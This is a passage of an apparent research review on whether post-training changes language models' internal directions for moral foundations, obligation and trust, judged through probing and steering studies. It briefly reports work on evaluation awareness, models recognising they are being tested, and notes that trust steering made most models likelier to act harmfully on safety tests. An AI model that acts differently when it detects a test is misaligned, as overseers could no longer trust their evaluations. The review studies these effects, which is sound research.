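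However, the test does not rule out vocabulary as an explanation. Yu and colleagues checked that the scenarios had similar lengths and did not share a negative tone, but a Reddit post about loyalty is likely to contain words such as *friend* or *betray*. A comparison with averaged word vectors, like the one *World Properties without World Models* makes, would help check this.

### A consistent but weak separation

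Yu and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to compare the scores of loyalty posts along the direction with those of posts without moral content. This is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move for the two groups to have the same distribution. They divided this distance by the typical spread within a group. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the result is the number of standard deviations between their averages.

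All 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed a separation, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71, with the highest for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B. Of the five foundations, authority had the highest median separation across the seven base models and loyalty had the lowest.

| Foundation | Median separation in base models | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.24 | 0.56 |

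An AUROC of 0.56 is only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Two bell curves 0.24 standard deviations apart overlap by about 90%. The base models' loyalty directions therefore carry some information about loyalty, but too little to sort individual posts.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the separation. The figure for each model and foundation comes from the layer with the largest separation, chosen from the layers where the moral posts scored higher, as they should. The largest of 32 noisy measurements is usually larger than a typical one. The Wasserstein distance also cannot be negative, so even two random samples of the same posts would show a small separation. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels, as Maruyama and Pace did for harmful requests, would show how much of a separation of 0.16 could arise by chance.

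However, the method may miss much of what the models represent. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the difference between two averages detected truthfulness and sentiment much less reliably than the best probe did. A probe trained on labelled Reddit posts might therefore detect loyalty in the same activations much more reliably. The 35 separations are better evidence that base models represent the foundations than of how well they represent them.

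The base version of Llama-3.1-8B has an especially poor loyalty direction. In its later layers, the separation for loyalty stays near zero, and the loyalty posts sometimes score lower than the others. If this direction failed to steer the post-trained model, it would be hard to attribute the failure to post-training. The base model's weak refusal direction in Du and colleagues' study raises the same problem.

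### Loyalty and authority nearly coincide

Yu and colleagues also measured how well the models separate the foundations from each other. They computed directions that contrast two foundations, such as loyalty and authority, and tested them on posts with those two labels. Loyalty and authority were close in all 14 models, with separations ranging from 0.06 in the post-trained Mistral-7B to 0.27 in the post-trained Qwen2.5-32B. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B the separation was 0.07, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Authority and sanctity were 0.82 apart in the same model.

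Moral Foundations Theory predicts that loyalty and authority should be close, since it places both in the binding cluster, but the models otherwise do not match the theory. Sanctity, the third member of that cluster, stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. Fairness, which the theory pairs with care, was closer to authority than to care, also in 12 of the 14. The models therefore seem to place fairness, loyalty and authority close together, and care and sanctity apart from each other. Human data do not always fit the theory's two clusters either, and the relations between foundations vary across societies.

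Yu and colleagues suggest that pretraining and post-training both reward compliance, and that this brings fairness, loyalty and authority closer together. Post-training cannot be the main cause of the closeness between loyalty and authority, because all seven base models already show it. Post-training may have increased that closeness, since the tightest clusters of all three foundations occur in three post-trained models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B). The closeness may also come partly from the content of the posts. Someone who complains that a colleague went over the manager's head is writing about both rank and the team, so an annotator who must choose one label could reasonably choose either authority or loyalty.

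A finding about the "loyalty direction" in these models may therefore also be about authority. If post-training makes a model more responsive to that direction, the model might give more weight to standing by a group or to obeying its leader. These would be quite different changes in an assistant, and a contrast with breaches of convention cannot distinguish them.

### Gains in some families, losses in others

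To measure the effect of post-training, Yu and colleagues found the layer where each base model best separated a moral foundation, then measured the separation at that layer in the post-trained version. The results differed by model family.

| Model | Change in separation after post-training |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Care rose by 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No foundation changed by more than 0.14 |
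| Mistral-7B | Sanctity rose by 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All five foundations fell, by 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-30B | Milder changes, mostly losses |

Loyalty and authority became harder to separate from ordinary text in Qwen2.5-7B and changed little in Llama-3.1-70B. The largest gains were in care and sanctity. Some of the smaller changes depend on the choice of measure. When the researchers recalculated all 35 changes with AUROC, five had the opposite sign.

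Fixing the layer also biases the comparison towards losses. If post-training moves a model's best separation of loyalty from layer 20 to layer 24 without weakening it, the separation measured at layer 20 will still fall. Chance adds to the bias, because the layer with the highest score of 32 in the base model probably got it partly by luck, which is unlikely to recur at the same layer in the post-trained model. The gains in Llama and Mistral are therefore more convincing than the losses in Qwen. When Yu and colleagues compared each model at its own best layer, separation still rose in Llama and Mistral, while in the Qwen2.5 models it fell or stayed about the same.

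Post-training had a clearer effect on the number of layers with reversed scores, where posts expressing a foundation scored lower on its direction than posts without moral content. Averaged over the five foundations, these reversals occurred at 33% of the 32 layers in the base Llama-3.1-8B and 4% in its post-trained version. In Llama-3.1-70B, they fell from 25% to 3%. The rates changed much less in the other model families.

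The same weights processed the scenarios and the Reddit posts, so a reversal means that the difference between loyalty and convention in one kind of text did not carry over to the other. Post-training seems to have made the Llama models' representations more consistent across kinds of text. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, loyalty and authority kept the right order throughout the network, and the remaining problems were with fairness. Looking only at a base model's best layer would not have revealed this improvement in generality.

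### Steering a model's answers to a questionnaire

To test whether the directions affect the output, Yu and colleagues added each foundation's direction to the activations, scaled to at most a fifth of their usual length, and gave the model items from a standard moral foundations questionnaire. They calculated the average rating from the model's probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5, without having it write an answer. A model that gave 3 and 4 a probability of 50% each would score 3.5. The slope is the change in this score per unit of steering strength.

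In 68 of 70 cases, the score for a foundation rose roughly linearly with the strength. Post-training raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B. In all four Qwen pairs, post-training lowered the slope to between a quarter and a half of the base model's value. The effects are modest in absolute terms, since a slope of 1.42 moves the average rating by 0.28 points on the five-point scale at the maximum strength of 0.2.

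Yu and colleagues found that loyalty and authority were the hardest foundations to steer in the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B. For pushes of equal absolute size, the slope was 0.239 for care, 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. Steering with a handful of related sparse autoencoder features had more effect on both loyalty and authority. They conclude that post-training partly submerged these concepts in the direction for social norms rather than erasing them. That is possible, but the case study covers only the post-trained model, so it can't show whether post-training submerged the two concepts or they were already hard to steer in the base model.

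In another test, Yu and colleagues report authority-related figures for every pair. They computed a direction from authority to care and measured its effect on two other measures, a questionnaire about personal values and a single question about the model's political views. Pushing a model along this direction, away from authority, should make it value conformity less and describe itself as less conservative, so both slopes should be negative.

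| Model | Conformity, base → post-trained | Conservatism, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.23 → −1.21 | +0.16 → +0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.07 → −0.17 | +0.19 → 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.06 → −0.25 | +0.09 → −0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.09 → 0.00 | −0.68 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.07 → −0.04 | −0.59 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.20 → −0.01 | −0.67 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.08 → +1.09 | +0.15 → +0.14 |

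The effects for conformity were again stronger after post-training in Llama and Mistral, and weaker in Qwen2.5. The three base Qwen2.5 models readily changed their political self-description, but their post-trained versions did not change it at all (the zeros in the last column). The explanation may have little to do with moral concepts. Developers often train assistants to avoid taking political positions, and an assistant that puts almost all its probability on one answer will hardly change its response, whatever happens to its concept of authority.

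Steering changes a model's average rating less when the model already strongly favours one answer. Suppose a model is choosing between ratings of 3 and 4, and steering raises the log-odds of 4 by 1. If the two ratings are equally likely before steering, the probability of 4 rises from 50% to 73% and the average rating rises by 0.23. If the model initially favours 3 by a log-odds of 5, the probability of 4 rises from 0.7% to 1.8% and the average rating rises by only 0.01, about a twentieth as much. Qwen's smaller slopes could thus reflect more confident answers, and Llama's and Mistral's larger slopes could partly reflect a better grasp of how to fill in a questionnaire. Comparing the models' unsteered probabilities would help to test these explanations.

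The method itself seems to have failed for the post-trained Qwen3-30B. On a four-option general knowledge test scored the same way, this model got 26% right, about the same as guessing, while its base version got 76%. The probabilities at that position evidently did not reflect the model's answers, so its questionnaire scores are not reliable either. Both cases that failed to show a straight line came from this model.

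### How much "rewiring" is there?

Yu and colleagues describe their overall result as selective rewiring of a structure that pretraining had already produced. The claim that pretraining produced this structure is well supported, because every base model showed some separation for every foundation. But their base models may have been trained on text written by or for assistants, as Olmo 3's base model was, so the structure may not come only from ordinary human writing.

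The change is more selective in some model families than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, care gained far more than the other moral foundations. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five foundations declined, which looks more like a general change in the activations than a change to particular concepts. The study doesn't include an unrelated control concept, such as truth or sentiment, that could help distinguish these explanations.

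Yu and colleagues' measurements don't settle whether the concepts themselves changed, as the word "rewiring" suggests they did. They compared separations, distances between foundations and the effects of steering, but not the cosine between a base model's direction and its descendant's. A loyalty direction could therefore have rotated, like the assistant direction, without any loss of separation. The best sign that the concepts changed is the tighter cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority in some post-trained models.

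There is also evidence from sparse autoencoders. In the base Llama-3.1-8B, their features matched the directions for loyalty and fairness better than those for authority and sanctity. In the post-trained version, they matched the directions for care and sanctity best. But the two autoencoders were trained on different text and limited the number of active features in different ways, so the change may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

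### Legal principles in base and post-trained models

The only comparison of how base and post-trained models represent obligation internally is an exploratory experiment on 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases, and its result points the other way. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each ruling from 0 to 1 on how much it relied on each of five principles: free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. The experimenter then prompted base and post-trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters with the facts of each case, a list of the principles, and a question about how the court should rule. The experimenter recorded the activation at the last token and fitted a linear probe to predict the five scores from it.

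The post-trained models' activations predicted the scores better than chance in every family except Qwen2.5-32B. In over 99% of comparisons, the probe did better with the real scores than with scores shuffled among the cases. The base models did not consistently beat the shuffled scores. The gain was largest in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 27B. If these results are taken at face value, post-training gave most of these models a representation they had lacked.

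However, a linear probe trained on 49 cases has thousands of weights to fit, so it can easily miss a concept that is present. The prompt also suits assistants. At the prompt's last token, a post-trained model is about to give a ruling and name the principles behind it, while a base model may be about to add another exam question. The base model could represent due process well while reading the facts but not have it active at the last token. In that case, post-training would have changed when the model uses the concept rather than creating it. Testing the activations at the end of the facts, before the question, would distinguish these two explanations.

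The interventions were similarly inconclusive. The experimenter copied activations from a post-trained model into its base version to see whether the base model would name the right principles. This worked in Gemma 2 27B, but most of the other base models wrote incoherent text. Steering Gemma towards a principle made the principle appear in 11 of the 25 cases where it had been absent. Steering Gemma away from a principle removed it in 5 cases and made it more prominent in 7.

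Even a clean result would concern obligation only indirectly. Federalism concerns how the states and the national government divide power, and free expression mostly protects what people may do. A probe for these principles detects the grounds of a legal decision, not whether the model represents someone as having to do something.

### Assistants use fewer expressions of obligation

The remaining evidence is behavioural. Hart and colleagues counted seven expressions (*must*, *ought to*, *need to*, *has to*, *have to*, *had to* and *should*) in text written by people and by assistants. For fiction, they compared stories by Reddit users with stories that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the same 150 prompts. They also compared several kinds of non-fiction.

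| Kind of text | People, per 10,000 words | Assistants, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 25.7 | 7.6 (GPT-4o), 9.7 (Claude) |
| Narrative non-fiction | 13.5 | 9.9 (GPT-4o) |
| Questions and answers | 29.2 | 21.8 (ChatGPT) |
| School essays | 52.9 | 25.3 (GPT-4o) |
| Personal advice | 47.9 | 13.0 to 23.1 (eleven assistants) |
| Judgements of personal conflicts | 51.0 | 11.9 to 33.5 (eleven assistants) |

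At these rates, people would use about one of these seven expressions in a 400-word story, and GPT-4o would use about one in every three such stories. General differences in vocabulary don't explain the gap, because GPT-4o underused only about 4% of the 300 most common words as severely as these expressions.

The shortfall depends on the word and the genre. In fiction, both assistants underused *must* and *should*. In question answering and narrative non-fiction combined, they used *must* more often than people did (3.4 against 2.5 times per 10,000 words), and also *need to*. The largest gap in those two genres was in *have to*, which the assistants used 1.7 times per 10,000 words and people used 5.3 times. One story prompt is about a mother who fears that her daughter is turning into a Disney princess. The human writer has a character cry "I have to! I have to, for my own safety!", while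 in GPT-4o's version someone suggests that "we really need to talk about these proposals". Hart and colleagues read this as a shift from personal compulsion to procedure.

Hart and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to pretraining, because models learn mostly from edited prose, which uses fewer of these expressions than informal writing. As evidence, they note that assistants from independent developers all show the gap. But these assistants were also all post-trained on polite and helpful replies, so the gap could come from either stage, and they accept that both may contribute. They also tested whether assistants follow the norms of published books, and the results were mixed. Assistants underused five of the seven expressions whether or not these had become more common in books since 1960.

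Their study includes no base models, although several of the eleven advice-givers are Llama and Mistral models with published base versions. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) compared human writing with text from Llama 3 models and GPT-4o on a broad set of grammatical and rhetorical features, and found that post-trained models differed from people more than base models did. Preference optimisation is also a leading suspected cause of the overuse of words such as *delve*. If post-training shifts style in general, it may well have widened the gap in words of obligation, but showing this would require counting those words in base models' own stories.

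Such a count would still not show what happened to the concept. An assistant may represent a duty clearly but phrase it as a suggestion because its trainers preferred a gentle tone.

### Assistants over-read the same expressions

Assistants seem to give words such as *must* and *ought to* too much weight when they read them. *Deontological Keyword Bias* inserted one of these keywords into everyday sentences that describe no duty, such as one about adding protein powder to a daughter's shake. It also removed the keyword from sentences about duties that come with a role, such as a laboratory technician keeping samples sealed. It then asked models whether each sentence was "deontic", meaning that it expresses a duty.

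| Model | Everyday sentences judged deontic, without → with keyword | Role duties judged deontic, without → with keyword |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% → 98% | 6% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% → 86% | 6% → 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% → 54% | 98% → 100% |
| Gemma-9B | 1% → 89% | 90% → 100% |
| Qwen-7B | 2% → 88% | 39% → 97% |

GPT-4o and the large Llama model judged almost entirely by whether a sentence contained a keyword such as *must* or *ought to*. They classified adding protein powder as a duty when the sentence said somebody "ought to" add it, but did not classify the technician's work as a duty when the keyword was missing. Negation made little difference to GPT-4o, which gave the same verdict on 98% of everyday sentences with forms such as *must not*. The keywords also influenced people, but less strongly. On a five-point scale, *must* raised people's average rating of everyday sentences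 from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o's ratings went below 1, the lowest rating people could give.

Part of the effect may come from how the question was worded. Linguists call *must* a deontic modal when it expresses duty, so a model that labels "I must play with the boy's cars" as deontic is not plainly wrong. The human participants instead judged whether the context implied an obligation. When asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without a keyword. Other models still followed the keyword.

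Two further results suggest that the models understand duty better than their first answers indicated. Showing them four labelled examples and asking them to reason reduced the share of keyword sentences they judged deontic from 88% to 28% on average, and they still recognised real duties. The researchers also wrote 110 scenarios in which an emergency prevents someone from keeping an obligation, such as a volunteer who has promised to help at a food bank but must rush to a family member. Adding keywords made little difference to the models' answers about whether the person still had to comply. The models apparently rely on keywords more when labelling a sentence than when weighing a conflict.

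The researchers suggest that instruction tuning causes the bias, because it rewards models for treating "you must" in a prompt as binding. They did not test this, and their study does not compare any base model with its post-trained version. It lists the small Llama and Gemma models without saying whether they are base or post-trained. A base model could take the same test after seeing a few worked examples, as in Du and colleagues' experiments. Worked examples also weaken the bias, so the post-trained model would need to see the same ones.

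### Separating a duty from its keyword

The evidence for loyalty and authority thus includes directions found in seven matched pairs of models, a test on independent text, and steering in both versions, though each has weaknesses. There is no such evidence for obligation. The studies of *must* and *should* don't compare matched pairs, and the legal experiment, which does, measures other concepts.

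The sentences from *Deontological Keyword Bias* could supply a suitable direction, because they allow duty and wording to vary separately. In one of its examples, a father of two updates his children's emergency contact details at school, which is a duty. In another, the same father plays soccer with them in the yard, which is not. Either sentence can include *must* or leave it out. Let D₁ and D₀ be the average activations for duties with and without the keyword, and N₁ and N₀ the averages for actions that are not duties. Then two directions follow:

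v_duty = ½ [(D₁ − N₁) + (D₀ − N₀)]

v_keyword = ½ [(D₁ − D₀) + (N₁ − N₀)]

The duty direction averages over the wording, and the keyword direction averages over whether there is a duty. A researcher could compute both directions in a base model and in its post-trained version, and measure the angle between them in each. If the duty direction had turned towards the keyword direction, post-training would have changed the model's concept of obligation. If both directions had stayed in place but the keyword direction now had more influence on the model's answers, post-training would have changed only how the model uses the concept.

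## What happens to trust?

No published study appears to have extracted the same trust direction from a base model and from its post-trained version. Each existing study covers only base models or only post-trained models, and the studies use *trust* to mean different things.

| What the study measures | Models tested | Training of those models |
|---|---|---|
| One character's trust in another | GPT-J-6B | Base model |
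| How trustworthy a product review seems to readers | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B | Post-trained, then fine-tuned on trust labels |
| An assistant's reliance on its user's claims | Six models from the Qwen3.5, Olmo 3 and Llama-3.1 families | Post-trained |

The only base model in the table was tested for trust between characters, but none of the post-trained models were. Any difference between the studies could therefore come from the different meanings of *trust* rather than from training.

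### Trust between two colleagues

In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) asked which human theory of trust best matches the geometry of GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer base model. They had GPT-4o write one-line stories about Katherine and Alice, two software engineers on the same team. For each concept, 100 stories showed it and 100 showed its opposite. In one story showing willingness, Alice organises a team event because Katherine is too busy. In one showing the opposite, Katherine asks for help with her development environment and Alice sends her to IT support.

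The researchers ran the stories through GPT-J and computed one direction per concept from the difference between the two sets, averaged over all tokens and layers. They computed each concept's direction twice, once for each person, because Katherine can trust Alice without Alice trusting her.

A cosine of 0.5 could be high or ordinary for directions extracted this way. To find out, the researchers took 30 emotions and attitudes, such as pride, jealousy and patience, which gave 60 directions, and compared every pair. Only 20% of the cosines were above 0.6, so they used 0.6 as the threshold for a close match. They then measured how close Katherine's trust in Alice is to the concepts that each of five theories links to trust.

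| Theory | Average cosine with trust | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | 0.73 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | 0.70 | 7 of 9 |
| McAllister | 0.67 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight | 0.66 | 5 of 6 |
| Mayer | 0.45 | 5 of 9 |

Castelfranchi's theory, which treats trust as a set of beliefs about someone's competence, willingness and predictability, fitted best on both measures. Its lead is small, though, and counting concepts favours theories with many of them. McKnight's theory would come first if the theories were ranked by the share of their concepts above the threshold.

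Mayer's theory, which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, fit worst because of two concepts, benevolence and risk, whose cosines with trust were −0.14 and −0.85. The other seven average about 0.72, nearly the same as Castelfranchi's ten. The stories about risk show Katherine willing or unwilling to take a risk to help Alice, but in Mayer's definition the risk comes from depending on Alice, for instance by letting her finish work that Katherine will answer for. The poor fit may therefore come from the stories rather than from GPT-J's concept of trust.

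The threshold is also less strict than it seems. Half of the 30 concepts are positive and half are negative, so about half of all pairs mix the two, and these mixed pairs probably have low cosines. If only the unmixed pairs have cosines above 0.6, about 40% of them pass. The concepts closest to trust were confidence, experience and reputation, which are all desirable in a colleague. A direction that only separated good working relationships from bad ones could produce a similar table.

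GPT-J, which has had no assistant training, distinguishes stories about trust from stories about distrust, much as the seven base models in Yu and colleagues' study distinguished loyalty. Debnath and colleagues did not test a post-trained model, but the same stories could be given to the base and post-trained versions of a newer model.

### Reviews that readers trust

A model can also represent how trustworthy a text seems. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, used 1,400 accounts of products people had bought, each rated by readers for trustworthiness. They conclude that models learn to recognise trustworthiness during pretraining. However, the models they call "base" are the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their before-and-after comparison therefore shows what additional fine-tuning does to a finished assistant, and can't separate the effects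 of pretraining from those of post-training.

The researchers gave each model a review and told it to rate the review's trustworthiness as "high" or "low". They recorded the output of every attention head (a part of a layer that gathers information from earlier tokens) at the last token, and trained a separate probe on each head. The best probe was right 61.8% of the time in Qwen, 66.5% in Llama and 66.9% in Mistral.

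Part of this accuracy comes from choosing the best head out of many. The test set contained a fifth of the reviews, or 280. With evenly split labels, probes that guess at random would average 50% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and the best of 1,000 would reach about 60%. Llama and Mistral are well above that, but Qwen is barely above it.

Yeo and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the trustworthiness labels using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

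| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Best single-head probe before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 63.3% | 61.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 66.2% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.8% | 66.9% | 66.5% |

The accuracies before and after fine-tuning appear to be for the models' own one-word answers. If so, Llama already had information that could have made its answers about ten points more accurate, and fine-tuning taught it to use that information.

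The probes improved slightly after fine-tuning, but trustworthiness remained easiest to read in the same middle-to-late layers. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning sharpened the existing representation without reorganising it. Their evidence supports this for which layers carry the signal. But they trained new probes on the fine-tuned models, and these would work just as well if the direction representing trustworthiness had rotated.

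The same activations also predicted whether reviewers thought they had been treated fairly, felt certain about what had happened, or held themselves responsible. Psychologists connect these judgements with trust. But the scores are hard to compare because the study reports them as F1, which depends on how common a label is. If a label applied to 80% of the reviews, a probe that always predicted it would get an F1 of 0.89.

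Recognising that a review is trustworthy is different from trusting its writer. A reader can find a review sincere and still not buy the product. In this experiment the model only had to rate the review, and nothing it did next depended on whether the review was true.

### Taking the user's word for it

Lasnier and colleagues come closer to Mayer's definition. Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 conversations for their TrustMI framework, each ending with a user message and two possible replies. Both replies help the user, but only one relies on a claim the assistant can't check.

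In one conversation, the assistant gives a torque of 13 newton-metres for the intake manifold bolts of a 2018 Camry, and the user objects that an email from the manufacturer changed this to 18. In the trusting reply, the assistant accepts 18, while in the distrustful one it tells the user to use 18 only if the updated sheet confirms it. In another conversation, the user asks for a reference letter for a teenager who handled a garden's seed money honestly. The trusting letter praises his integrity with the money, while the distrustful one mentions only that he has experience managing it.

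Trusting replies average 165 words and distrusting replies 174, so length is a weak clue to which kind a reply is. In a check of 60 pairs, people and the model that screened the data agreed 88% of the time on which reply was the trusting one.

The researchers didn't compute a direction by subtracting averages. They kept the model's weights fixed and used 1,800 of the conversations to learn a vector for every layer. These vectors together form a steering matrix. Steering at strength α adds α times each vector to the activations at its layer. Adding the vectors should make the trusting reply T more probable relative to the distrustful reply D, and subtracting them should do the opposite. For each pair of replies, training minimises

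−log σ( dβ [ log(p_d(T) / p₀(T)) − log(p_d(D) / p₀(D)) ] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), d is +1 when the vectors are added and −1 when they are subtracted, p_d is the probability of a reply with steering, p₀ is its probability without steering, and β is 0.5. If steering does nothing, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If adding the vectors doubles the probability of the trusting reply and halves that of the distrustful one, the bracket is about 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.41.

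This method finds the vectors that best produce the desired replies, while averaging measures how activations differ between two sets of texts. The model may not normally use these vectors to decide whom to trust, which matters when comparing models.

### How well does the steering work?

Lasnier and colleagues trained matrices for Qwen3.5 (9 and 27 billion parameters), Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion), Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B. They tested the matrices on the remaining 200 conversations at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each steered reply with an unsteered one and picked the more trusting of the two. It judged every pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the reply shown first.

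The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the steered reply won, so 50% means no effect. In all six models, win rates were low at negative strengths and high at positive ones. The judge agreed with people on 78% of 60 comparisons, which is enough to establish the direction of the effect but leaves its exact size uncertain.

The capability controls covered airline customer service, graduate-level science questions, difficult reasoning problems and calling software functions. At strengths of −1 and 1, each model's average over the four tests stayed within 2.7 percentage points of its unsteered average. At −2 and 2, some models' averages fell further. The average for Qwen3.5-9B fell by nearly 5 points at −2, mostly because its score on the reasoning problems dropped from 22.6% to 13.3%.

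Strong distrust also made some assistants worse at harmless multi-step tasks. At −2, Olmo 3 7B's score fell from 30.3% to 7.2%, although it refused about as often as before (roughly 11% of tasks). Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate on harmless tasks rose from 0.8% to 13.3%. The training pairs contained no refusals, so the matrix must have affected more in Llama-3.1-70B than reliance on the user's claims.

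On safety tests, lowering trust made all six models less likely to do something harmful, and raising it made most of them more likely to.

When the researchers added the trust-lowering vectors only to the user's messages, the models relied on text from their tools as much as before. Adding the same vectors to the tools' text reduced the models' reliance on that too. A general increase in caution would probably have affected both sources, so the matrix seems to control how much the model relies on a particular source.

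### Two matrices with the same effect

For each model, Lasnier and colleagues trained one matrix to act on the user's last message as the model reads it, and another to act on the assistant's reply as the model writes it. The two matrices had similar effects on trust but pointed in very different directions.

| Model | Cosine between the user-turn and assistant-turn matrices |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.165 |
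| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.135 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.038 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −0.019 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.059 |

Even the highest of these cosines corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees. A test on Qwen3.5-9B makes it less likely that the cosines are low because training finds a different solution every time. The team translated the conversations into Chinese, Spanish and French, trained a matrix on each version, and found cosines of 0.56 to 0.64 between the four languages. Changing the language therefore altered the result much less than changing the turn did. However, the cosines in the table come from averaging each matrix over its layers, which could hide agreement at a few layers.

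The user-turn matrix acts before the reply begins, so it could be changing how the model assesses the user. The assistant-turn matrix could leave that assessment as it was and change only the wording, for example by making the model more likely to add "if the sheet confirms it". Post-training could likewise make an assistant more trusting either by changing how it assesses people or only by teaching it to write replies that assume their claims are true.

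The low cosines also make it harder to compare a base model with its post-trained version. If a researcher learns a trust matrix in each and finds a cosine of 0.1, she can't conclude that post-training changed the concept, because two matrices within one model can differ as much and still have the same effect. She would have to steer the same turn in both models, train several matrices in each to see how much they vary, and test every matrix in the other model. A difference between averages would be easier to compare, since the texts determine it completely.

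### Trust or mere compliance?

An assistant often does what a user asks when it believes them, so a trust direction could be a compliance direction. Lasnier and colleagues compared their trust matrices with directions for refusal and sycophancy in the smallest model of each family. The average cosines were all below 0.02 in absolute value. This is weak evidence that trust is separate from compliance, because the two trust matrices are also nearly perpendicular to each other in some models.

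Their behavioural comparison is more useful. Steering along the sycophancy direction changed most scores on the safety tests and harmless tasks by less than 5 points. Steering along the refusal direction disrupted the models in general. In Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered the score on harmless tasks from 68.6% to 27.4% when the model was steered one way and to 4.8% when it was steered the other. Neither direction reproduced the effect of the trust matrices. But the comparison was uneven, since the refusal and sycophancy directions acted at one layer and the trust matrices acted at all of them. When the researchers trained a trust vector for a single layer, it had a similar but weaker effect.

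An exploratory experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated trust from compliance in the training data. The experimenter generated conversations with trustworthy and manipulative users. In one version, the assistant helped the trustworthy users and refused the manipulative ones, so a probe could tell the two groups apart by detecting refusal. In the other, the assistant refused everyone, so the probe had to rely on something else about the conversation. The experimenter also removed the part of each trust direction that lay along a separately computed compliance direction.

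In the smaller model, the trust directions had about the same effect on replies whichever version they came from, with or without the compliance part. Subtracting the compliance direction made the models refuse many harmless requests that looked suspicious, while subtracting a trust direction caused far fewer refusals, especially in the 8-billion-parameter model.

Trust therefore seems to be distinct from the compliance direction, but it may not be a belief about the user. The experimenter points out that the trust direction could make the model interpret any request charitably, and that the training conversations all concerned sensitive information or technology that someone could plausibly need for professional reasons. Removing one compliance direction also leaves any others in place. Both models were already assistants, so the separation between trust and compliance could have come from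 either pretraining or post-training.

### The nearest matched comparisons

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on eight emotions, one of them labelled trust. A clinical psychologist wrote short scenes that conveyed each emotion without naming it. In all six models, probes separated emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly. They identified the particular emotion 1% to 7% less accurately than in texts that named it.

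We can learn little from these results about trust in someone's claims, because the study's examples of trust show admiration. The study follows the psychologist Robert Plutchik's list of basic emotions, in which admiration is the most intense form of trust. But people can admire a chess player without relying on anything she tells them. Keeman also trained separate probes for each model, so the study doesn't show whether any direction moved.

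Human annotators in *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) agreed less about trust than about any other emotion, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.27 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Models often missed trust when the text didn't name it, as in a scene where someone helps a flustered mother with a distressed baby. Many readers would call that kindness. A matched study of trust would need clearer examples, such as a character who acts on a claim without checking it.

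*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) uses a method that could be applied to trust. Hollowell gave the same stories, in plain text, to the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and computed directions for 171 emotions in each model. The first main axis of these directions correlates with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, at 0.71 to 0.72 in the base models and 0.76 to 0.78 in the post-trained ones. This increase is smaller than the minimum Hollowell had set in advance for a meaningful change.

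Post-training thus preserved the overall arrangement of emotions, but it moved some emotions much more than others. Trust could be among the concepts that hardly move or among those that move a lot. The arrangement may also be stable partly because of vocabulary. Hollowell built a second set of directions from the models' static word vectors alone, and linear maps fitted to some of these emotions in one model correctly located all the others in another.

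Researchers have not compared directions for trust across training stages, but they have done so for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes for it at successive stages of the Olmo models. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with those of the post-trained checkpoints at 7 billion parameters, and 0.83 at 32 billion. After SFT the direction hardly moved, with cosines of at least 0.998 between SFT, DPO and the finished reasoning model. There is no particular reason to expect the same pattern for trust, because preference judges reward agreeable replies much more directly than they reward noticing a test. If trust did follow it, SFT would turn its direction by some 35 to 45 degrees and preference optimisation would leave it almost unchanged.

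### What remains undecided about trust

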